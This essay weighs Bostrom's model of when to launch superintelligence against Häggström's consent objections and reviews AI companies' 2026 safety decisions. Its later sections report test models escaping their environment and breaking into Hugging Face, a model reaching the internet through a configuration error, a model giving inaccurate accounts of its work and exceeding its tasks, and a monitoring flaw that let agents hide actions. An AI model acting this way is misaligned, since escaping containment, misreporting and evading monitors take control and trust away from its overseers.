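He also treats death as the worst that can happen. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that a few powerful people might control the AI and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some outcomes are worse than death, the highest risk worth taking is lower, but nobody can say how much lower without knowing how likely those outcomes are.

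### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, delaying AI makes it safer, but people die in the meantime, as a patient may die while waiting for a safer operation. Each year of safety research reduces by a fixed percentage the chance that a launch would kill everyone. Each year of delay also exposes people to the ordinary risk of death, which is 2.5 per cent a year if they have 40 years left on average.

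Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of research would remove 2 percentage points, roughly enough to compensate for the people who would die waiting. If the chance were already down to 10 per cent, another year would remove only 1 point, and waiting would cost more than it gained. The best time to launch is when the two effects balance. In Bostrom's formula, this happens when the risk has fallen to

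(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, expressed as a continuous rate (about 0.105 for a fall of a tenth each year). The result is then 19 per cent. If the risk starts higher, the best policy is to wait until it reaches 19 per cent, and if it starts lower, to launch at once. The starting risk changes how long people should wait but not the risk they should finally accept.

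A later version of the model adds a preference for earlier benefits, a life twice as good after the launch, and some aversion to risk. The table shows selected results from both versions.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, first version | Best delay, later version | Risk at launch, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | 5.0% |
| 20% | 1% | None | 4 days | 20.0% |
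| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.2% |

Delays are short when safety research goes very well, because the danger soon passes, and often when it goes badly, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper lists a delay of 14.3 years, but a reader pointed out online that its formula gives 31.4.

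Even after these delays, the risk at launch can be high, as the last column shows. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a society that started at 50 per cent would wait more than eight years and then launch with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. By comparison, Compton supposedly wanted the risk from the first atomic test to be below three in a million.

### What changes the best date

Many people care less about benefits far in the future. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as one today. Discounting considerably weakens the case for launching, because most of the 1,400 years are far off. If the only options are now and never, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best policy changes from launching immediately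 to waiting 29 years.

Much of that effect disappears if life after the launch would also be better. With the same discount rate, a life twice as good raises the limit for an immediate launch to about 72 per cent and removes the 29-year wait. If the improvement is large enough, impatience can even favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. The result therefore depends a good deal on how much better one expects life to be, which is hard to estimate.

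Bostrom also accounts for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He uses a typical estimate of this caution from health economics. But if we ignore any discounting of future years, someone this cautious would still accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining lifespan, which seems rash. More cautious people would want lower risks than his tables suggest.

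By contrast, Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. On this view, a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody who is badly off. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and the sick can't wait decades for a safer one. For the poor, the argument depends on their getting the treatment.

One objection is that a person who has reached seventy has had a full life, and that protecting the young matters more. Bostrom thinks this seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds of them would have given up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This shows that they valued their lives, but not that they would have risked their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

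The launch time that is best on average does not suit everyone alive today. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula, applied to individuals, implies that a woman of 85 with about 6 years left would do best to accept a launch at any risk below 61 per cent. A student of 20 with about 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent. There can be only one launch, and the 19 per cent risk that is best on average is too high for the student and lower than the woman needs.

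### Moving fast and then pausing

Nobody could launch superintelligence when Bostrom wrote, so he adds the time it would take to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as close enough to superintelligence for his purposes. He expects safety research to progress slowly before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it and use it in their work. He supposes, for example, that the risk might fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that.

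This makes a pause most useful just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year until AGI arrives. The best pause then lasts between three and four months. If people could also shorten the five years of development, they would do best to skip them entirely and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

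Safety tests would help further, because people could launch quickly after good results and wait after bad ones. In the same five-year scenario, with developers unsure how dangerous their system is, testing increases the average pause from 1.5 to about 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

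He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A government might exempt its armed forces, or development might move to less scrupulous countries. Enforcement might require oppressive surveillance. A temporary pause might become permanent, because the people in charge could always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, with younger people replacing them as they aged. These worries are reasonable, but haste carries a corresponding risk in each case, and he discusses those risks much less.

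Better medicine without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. If AGI were available now with a 50 per cent risk, and mortality fell to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would increase from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. Critics in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complain that he models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is. They also mention cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom answers that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait, but that research on ageing has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. That seems fair, but if a 40-year-old has even a moderate chance of benefiting from better treatments within her lifetime, the constant 2.5 per cent yearly death rate exaggerates what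 she loses by waiting.

### What happens when later generations count

All of these results leave out people who don't exist yet, even those who would be born soon. During a nine-year delay, more than a billion children would be born, and a failed launch would kill them along with everyone else. Including these children might not change the results much, since they would also gain from a success, but including everyone who could live after them changes the results enormously.

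Bostrom does not make the following calculation, but it needs only one addition to his simple model. Let *F* be the value of all later generations, measured in years of life for each person now alive. If the population stayed at its present size, *F* would be roughly the number of years for which humanity survived. Suppose that later generations will exist unless the launch fails, and that superintelligence makes their lives no better. Without a launch, the total is 40 + *F* for each living person. With one, it is 1,400 + *F* if the launch succeeds and nothing if it fails. Launching is therefore better if

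(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*

which simplifies to *x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

If *F* is zero, this gives Bostrom's 97 per cent. The limit falls to 10 per cent if *F* is 12,200, and to 1 per cent if *F* is 134,600. Humans have already existed for longer than 134,600 years. With Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, *F* is about 100 million, and the limit is roughly one in 74,000.

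The assumption that humanity is otherwise safe is doubtful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, so delaying it could leave people exposed for longer to engineered diseases and other new technologies. Forgoing AI is therefore risky for humanity as well as for individuals. If there is a chance *d* that something else would end humanity before later generations could live, and a successful launch would remove this danger, the limit becomes (1,360 + *d* × *F*) / (1,400 + *F*).

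| Value of later generations (*F*) | Limit if humanity is otherwise safe | Limit if it otherwise has a 10% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 12,200 | 10% | 19% |
| 134,600 | 1% | 11% |
| 100 million | 0.0014% | 10% |

As *F* grows, the limit approaches *d*. Someone who cares mainly about the long future should therefore compare the risk from AI with the risk of doing without it, and the long lives of the present generation hardly affect that comparison.

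That comparison is still between launching AI now and never launching it. Most other dangers to humanity would presumably be spread over a long time, while safety research might reduce the risk from AI fairly quickly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance per century that something else will end humanity, and that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If only humanity's survival matters, the best policy is to wait about 28 years, until the risk from AI is down to 1 per cent. If only existing people matter, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to wait eight months and launch when the risk is 19 per cent.

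Even mild concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the first version of the timing model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. The eight-month delay became 11 years, which reduces the risk from 19 to about 6 per cent and leaves people with a life expectancy of another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. Wherever launching immediately had been best in that version, the best choice became a delay of at least four years, although waiting achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress.

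### What the living want for the future

One can object to Bostrom's calculation without claiming that future people have any rights, because people alive today have wishes about what happens after their deaths. Many hope to have descendants, and many don't want the world to end. If those wishes count among their interests, a gamble can be bad for a person even if it raises her life expectancy.

Bostrom considers concern for others, but mostly among people who already exist. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her young grandchildren, and they might accept an earlier one for hers, so he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true within families, but a wish for humanity to continue is not offset by a similar wish that favours speed. He acknowledges in a footnote that people may want humanity to continue, but leaves this preference out of his models.

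In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores what most people want, including his own concern for later generations. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find even 1 per cent outrageous. He has no survey to support this. If he is right, a planner who followed Bostrom's calculation would have to decide that people misunderstand their own interests.

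In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers that governments and voters give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Both spend far more on amenities for the present population than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave large debts to their successors. His critics reply that caring less about later people is very different from not minding whether there are any. They suggest asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death.

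The critics have the stronger arguments. One of Bostrom's defenders cites Schubert and colleagues' finding that few people judge extinction uniquely bad, but the same researchers found that most people think it is bad. The reader's calculation suggests that the best date could move by a decade even if people care less about their descendants than about themselves.

### A chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing most people

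In another footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe in his models could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. A reader replied online with a case in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent another 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years of life per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now. On the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, and better than doing nothing. Hardly anyone would accept killing almost eight billion people on those terms.

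Choosing the survivors by lottery doesn't make the offer much more attractive. Each person would have the same 3 per cent chance of a very long life as in Bostrom's gamble. In one respect the lottery is better than the gamble, because 240 million people would survive and could have children, whereas a failed gamble would leave nobody. The reader concluded that anyone who cares at all about later generations should find the gamble worse than an offer they already consider monstrous. He added that the comparison works just as well with the lower risks in Bostrom's other models.

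Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable would be misleading. There may also be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good or bad. He also noted that the lottery, unlike the gamble, leaves some people dead while others live for centuries, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

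These are good answers, but they limit what the models can show. If two choices with the same expected years of life can differ morally because one of them is killing, then comparing expected years can't settle whether a launch is permissible. "Letting technology advance" is also a generous description of a launch, because somebody would have to build the system and turn it on, knowing that it had perhaps a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

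### Whether the usual case for delay is utilitarian

Some supporters of faster development directly attack the argument from later generations. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often use that argument to justify a long delay in AI development, even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Bostrom himself defended its main premise in 2003.

The objection is that AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid could destroy all civilisation. A utilitarian counts wellbeing in any being, human or not, so she should care whether those systems would have good lives. If their lives would be as good as human ones, an AI takeover would lose very little of the future's value. The usual case for delay would then depend on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason. The main utilitarian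 loss would be the deaths of people now alive, who also stand to gain most from a successful launch.

Critics reply that nobody knows whether such AI systems would be conscious, or would value anything worth having. Supporters answer that, given this uncertainty, a future run by AI could also be better than a human one.

If *F* is 134,600, the limit is 1 per cent when a failed launch leaves nothing of value. It rises only to 2 per cent if the AI systems' future would be worth half as much as humanity's, and to 9 per cent if it would be worth nine tenths as much. For the limit to be near 97 per cent again, a utilitarian has to expect the future without people to be about as good as the one with them, and ignorance alone doesn't support that expectation.

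The objection succeeds against someone who claims that the case for delay follows from utilitarianism alone. But many people who oppose extinction never claimed that. Frick thinks humanity is valuable in itself, and Scheffler thinks people's present projects depend on having successors. Both openly prefer a human future, and calling that preference non-utilitarian doesn't show that it is mistaken. A person can also object to somebody else risking her life without having any theory about the future.

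### Whether a benefit gives permission

If Bostrom's figures are right and a launch would raise the life expectancy of every living person, each of them has a reason to agree to it. That does not show that anyone may go ahead without their agreement. The surgery analogy suggests that the risk might be worth taking, but also that the decision belongs to the patient. Even if a surgeon knows that an operation would give his patient another twenty years on average, he may not operate if she understands the odds and refuses.

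Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and proposes that developers should need the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom could reply that he was comparing dates for AGI and made no claim about who may choose between them. Häggström calls the paper's stated limits "a kind of deniability clause", which seems harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept. But Bostrom also ends by advising a quick move towards AGI, so it matters who is entitled to act on that advice.

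Doctors may sometimes operate without consent, for instance when a patient arrives unconscious and will die within the hour. The expected benefit is then the main justification for operating. Humanity differs from such a patient because people can say what they think. On Bostrom's own assumptions, if the launch were delayed a year to ask them, the average person would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before it happened. That is a serious loss, but it is far smaller than the risk he would often accept in order to launch.

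Benefit matters more on Raz's account of legitimate authority, since a developer could argue that its decision serves everyone's interest in staying alive. But the developer would have to know the risk, for which Bostrom gives a range from 1 to 99 per cent, and how each person weighs a long life against an early death.

The people who decide may also have different interests from everyone else. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that individual actors may accept more risk than is best for humanity, and that sharing safety research can then increase the danger. Suppose a launch is good for humanity only if the risk is below 5 per cent, but an ambitious developer will accept 30. The developer would not launch a system with a 40 per cent risk, but would launch it if a new safety technique cut the risk to 20 per cent, which is still too high for humanity.

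If every living person understood the gamble and freely accepted it, they would be much like Parfit's long-lived last generation, except that they would hope to have successors. The benefits Bostrom describes would help explain why their agreement was reasonable, but would not settle whether past or future people had a complaint.

The benefits also cannot replace the consent of children who are too young to give it. A newborn has about 73 years ahead of her, so an average based on people with 40 years left is a poor guide to her interests. If the risk began at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, parents applying Bostrom's formula on her behalf would wait until it reached 11 per cent, about five years after the best date for the average person.

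## AI companies' decisions to go on building, and the demand for consent

During 2026, a few American companies decided for themselves whether to keep building more capable AI systems, and on what terms. Developers of advanced AI do not ask parents what chance of death they would accept for a newborn in return for a very long life.

### Three decisions in 2026

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI reported in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon after, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human guidance.

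OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explained the company's response. For two weeks OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results its developers want, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI said it needed the time to isolate its research systems and monitor its models more closely. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

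OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety rules, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had some evidence for this. In simulated tests with very hard tasks, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also lost money and time to the pause, so it was more than a gesture. But OpenAI had written the requirements, designed the tests and judged the results.

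On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, called such decisions a trade-off.

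OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

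The third decision involved the American government. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. None of the four commitments sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

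OpenAI cited the danger of cyberattacks and unauthorised actions as the reason for its pauses, and did not mention extinction. Restarting a training run could end humanity only if there is a real chance that people will be unable to control a more capable system.

### What company heads and researchers believe

Several leaders of AI companies have said that AI could end humanity. Häggström recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at between 10 and 25 per cent. In May 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to write the statement and collect signatures, complained in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that private companies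 were deciding which risks were acceptable while the public had almost no say. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence.

These statements admit a danger without claiming a right to impose it on anyone. The accord comes closest to such a claim. Its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But responsibility for other people's safety doesn't include permission to risk it. An airline pilot, for example, may not try a stunt with passengers aboard, because she is responsible for their safety.

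Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (*Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk*) reports on a survey of 103 researchers by the online publication Cybernews in October 2026. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not plausible at all. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could be much less severe than extinction. A column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz cites a survey published in September in which the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar loss of control.

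In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, and human coders checked a sample. Of 209 conclusions about extinction and similar risks, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their views about what causes what.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects developers to build AI gradually and to find countermeasures as problems appear, much as spam filters followed spam. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and adds that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what today's systems can do. These two podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but their agreement on these points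 suggests that better evidence could narrow the dispute.

If LeCun is right, there may be no decision that risks extinction for anyone to authorise. But a company head who thinks the risk is 10 per cent can't justify going ahead by citing LeCun's confidence. It would be wrong for a hunter who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a shape in the bushes is a person to shoot just because his friend is sure it is a deer.

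### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his argument with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills all four of you, so you say no.

Häggström then compares the taxi with Altman's decision, in August 2025, about whether to release a model called GPT-5. He sees three differences, each of which he thinks strengthens the case for restraint. Everybody in the taxi knows the probability, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with the model. And the driver asks, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

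With AI, the possible gain seems to be larger as well as the possible loss. Five minutes is a trivial gain, but an AI system might do a great deal of good, as Häggström accepts. If Bostrom were right about lives of 1,400 years, the gain in life expectancy would far outweigh a 1 per cent risk. So the taxi case can't show that the risk from AI isn't worth taking.

The comparison between AI companies and a driver who wants to jump a bridge with passengers in the car works better as an argument about who has the right to decide. Suppose that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Jumping the bridge might now be worth the risk, but the driver should still ask his passengers. His willingness to share the danger may show that he is sincere, but it doesn't entitle him to decide for them, just as it doesn't excuse a drunk driver.

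OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and humanity survived. Its survival doesn't show that people consented to any risk the release posed. A driver who jumps his car over a gap without asking his passengers has risked their lives without their permission, even if the car lands safely.

### The Faust parameter and accumulated risk

Häggström accepts that nobody can avoid all risk, so there must be some chance of extinction small enough to ignore. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person choose the highest extinction risk from AI that she would accept, which he called her Faust parameter, after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil. His own is 2 per cent. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope that AI would protect people from them is worth a risk of that size. Häggström says only that his own parameter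 is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

Aaronson's limit applies to the whole future development of AI. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carries a risk *r* of ending humanity, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each release had a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49 per cent. Five companies that each released three major models a year would reach 35 releases in less than two and a half years.

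| Risk per release | Survival after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 | Releases before survival falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% | 35 |
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 per cent, each release would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700. Companies would also have to share the 2 per cent limit. If five companies each treated it as their own lifetime limit, the total risk could reach almost 10 per cent without any company exceeding its own limit.

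The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic, because the danger may come mostly from one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can produce safe systems at all. If there is a 2 per cent chance that they can't, and the first release would reveal it, the total risk from 35 releases would be close to 2 per cent instead of 51. But each generation of models is more capable than the last, and people learn only a little about a strong model from surviving a weak one.

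A limit of this kind is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. Häggström thinks the burden of proof is on the developers, and that their safety tests can't meet it. A finite number of tests can't cover every situation a model will face in use, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities or intentions from the testers. Testing is also dangerous, because the testers have to run the model to test it. This danger was mainly theoretical when he wrote in August 2025, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

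A Faust parameter also describes only one person's tolerance for risk. Aaronson would accept 2 per cent, but someone else might accept 10 per cent, or one in a million. Faust sold his own soul, whereas everyone shares one future, so a cautious person will run whatever risk the decision-maker chooses.

### Why medical consent does not carry over

In medicine, the usual answer to this problem is informed consent. A patient who understands the risks of an operation may refuse it, but her refusal stops only her own operation.

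People can't each accept or refuse a shared risk separately. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who considered in 2006 what would happen if every person affected by a project had to consent. If a new airport would have 100,000 neighbours and 99.9 per cent agreed to it, the other hundred could still stop it. A rule that gave everyone a veto would forbid nearly every large project, including many that have made people richer and healthier. But if the hundred can't stop the airport, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

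Pak-Hang Wong discussed the same difficulty in 2016 for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the earth's climate. Häggström thinks this is perhaps the closest comparison in the literature, since superhuman AI would also affect almost everyone on earth. He concludes that the medical idea of consent is a poor fit for engineering on this scale.

Consent may still matter when the risk is extinction, because people put up with ordinary impositions for reasons that don't apply here. Drivers put pedestrians in some danger without asking them, but most pedestrians also benefit from cars, the same traffic rules protect everyone, and a court can compensate the injured. Someone who lives near an airport can move. A person who objects to the risk from superintelligence can't escape it by moving, isn't imposing a similar risk on the developers, and couldn't be compensated by any court after extinction.

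A veto limited to extinction-level decisions would not apply to airports either. It would still be too strong, since one person could block the deflection of an asteroid. Häggström himself thinks it might be "a bit much" to require agreement from everybody. These drawbacks are a reason to look for the best substitute for a veto, but they do not justify going ahead without one.

### Majorities

He proposes agreement from a solid majority of the world's population instead. A majority can settle many questions for people who disagree, partly because the losers can try again, but they couldn't do that after extinction.

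A vote to wait, by contrast, leaves people free to vote again the next year, though some people who might have lived will have died in the meantime. That difference supports requiring much more than a simple majority to go ahead. It doesn't settle whether even 90 per cent could authorise a serious risk to the lives of the other 10 per cent.

No such vote has taken place, so the nearest evidence comes from polls. In the United States, they point towards caution:

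- The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the same poll, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control.
- A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not to stop it.
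- Over half of American voters in another study opposed companies' building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

Opinion differs in other countries. In early November 2026, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. In a sample representative by age, sex and region, 59 per cent thought the fears at least somewhat justified and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. People over 60 were the most worried (68 per cent) and those under 30 the least (49 per cent). On Bostrom's model, older people have the most to gain from an early launch. The survey gives no sign that they are impatient for one, but it doesn't refute him, because a person can fear losing control of AI and still want to take the risk.

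Hopes for AI vary between countries even more than fears do. A 2026 survey cited in Okaz found that 85 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in India thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 38 per cent in the United States. A majority of the world might therefore be more willing than a majority of Americans to let companies continue building AI, which is a problem for people who support a global vote only because they expect it to stop the companies.

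None of these findings shows how large a chance of extinction people would accept, or in return for what. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might accept a 1 per cent risk, or none. Answering a pollster also isn't consent, because respondents don't expect to authorise anything and may never have thought about the question before.

### Elected governments

In most countries, people leave complicated decisions about risk to a government they can vote out. A parliament may approve a nuclear power station even if some voters object, and few people think this violates the objectors' rights. An elected government could in principle consider the evidence on AI, debate it in public and decide.

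Häggström thinks that real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central campaign issue and voters understood it. In 2025 he saw no such elections. The American elections of November 2026 may have come a little closer. The Okaz column describes them as a crushing defeat for Trump's Republicans, and says that many Democratic candidates had promised to restrain AI and limit the spread of data centres. But opposing a data centre near one's home is different from judging whether to accept a risk of human extinction.

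An American election also leaves out about 96 per cent of the world's people. As with nuclear deterrence, one country's citizens can't accept a risk for everybody else, however well informed they are. An agreement among many governments would be better, although some governments don't represent their own people.

### What people would agree to

If nobody can collect everyone's actual consent, perhaps it is enough that people would consent if they understood the matter and thought about it reasonably. Doctors rely on something like this hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient.

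Reasonable people may still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose that half of them, after hearing all the evidence, would accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction for the sake of new medicines, and the rest would accept only 0.01 per cent. There is then no single answer to what reasonable people would agree to. A developer who insists that truly reasonable people would side with the first group is stating his own view of how much risk is acceptable.

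One advantage of hypothetical consent is that it can include future people. They can't vote, and governments answer to living voters, but we can imagine what they would say. Their answer depends on which future people we imagine, because the people who would exist after a launch are not the people who would exist if developers waited. Those who would exist after a successful launch would approve of it however dangerous it had been, so a trustee acting for them would offer little protection. The other group would prefer waiting.

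One could instead imagine somebody who doesn't know whether she will ever exist, and ask which policy she would choose. If she regards never existing as a terrible loss, she will want very little risk of extinction. If she thinks it is no loss, she will care only about how good life is for those who do exist. Her choice depends on her position in the dispute about possible people that divided Finneron-Burns from Beard and Kaczmarek, so her consent can't settle that dispute.

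### "Others would build it anyway"

Companies that go on building without anything like consent most often defend this by saying that somebody else would build the technology if they didn't. Häggström illustrates this defence with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control. Anthropic explained this partly by what would happen if only one developer paused.

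The defence has some force, because if a company's withdrawal would change nothing, nobody is worse off because it stayed. But this is true only if the company is almost perfectly replaceable. Suppose its withdrawal would reduce the chance that anyone builds superintelligence this decade from 90 to 88 per cent, and that superintelligence would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The overall risk would fall from 18 to 17.6 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to 32 million expected deaths.

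As with the nuclear states, each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, although together they could remove most of the danger. Häggström compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He says that such incentives explain the companies' behaviour but don't excuse it. Suppose I steal a television from an unlocked house because I am sure that another thief would take it tonight. Even if I am right, and the owner loses nothing extra, I had no right to take it.

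A company that sincerely wants to stop building, and continues only because others would not stop, has good reason to seek an agreement with them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement between governments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed without risks such as extinction, while leaving people free to use existing safe systems. Some people object that China would never accept limits, but Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world.

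The AI companies have shown that they can act together. Axios reports that by August 2026 all the leading ones had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping work. Pacing concerns how fast to build and doesn't address whether anyone is entitled to build superintelligence at all.

### "Better us than someone careless"

A second defence is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be a careful company. If a careful developer would run a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a careless one 30 per cent, the risk is 20 percentage points lower if the careful one builds it first.

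This comes closer to giving the companies standing to decide. If a bus driver is drunk on a mountain road, a sober passenger may take the wheel without holding a vote, because the danger is immediate and she is reducing it. But she may only bring the bus safely to a stop, and the passengers then decide what to do next. She may not drive on over the pass just because she thinks the other side is worth seeing.

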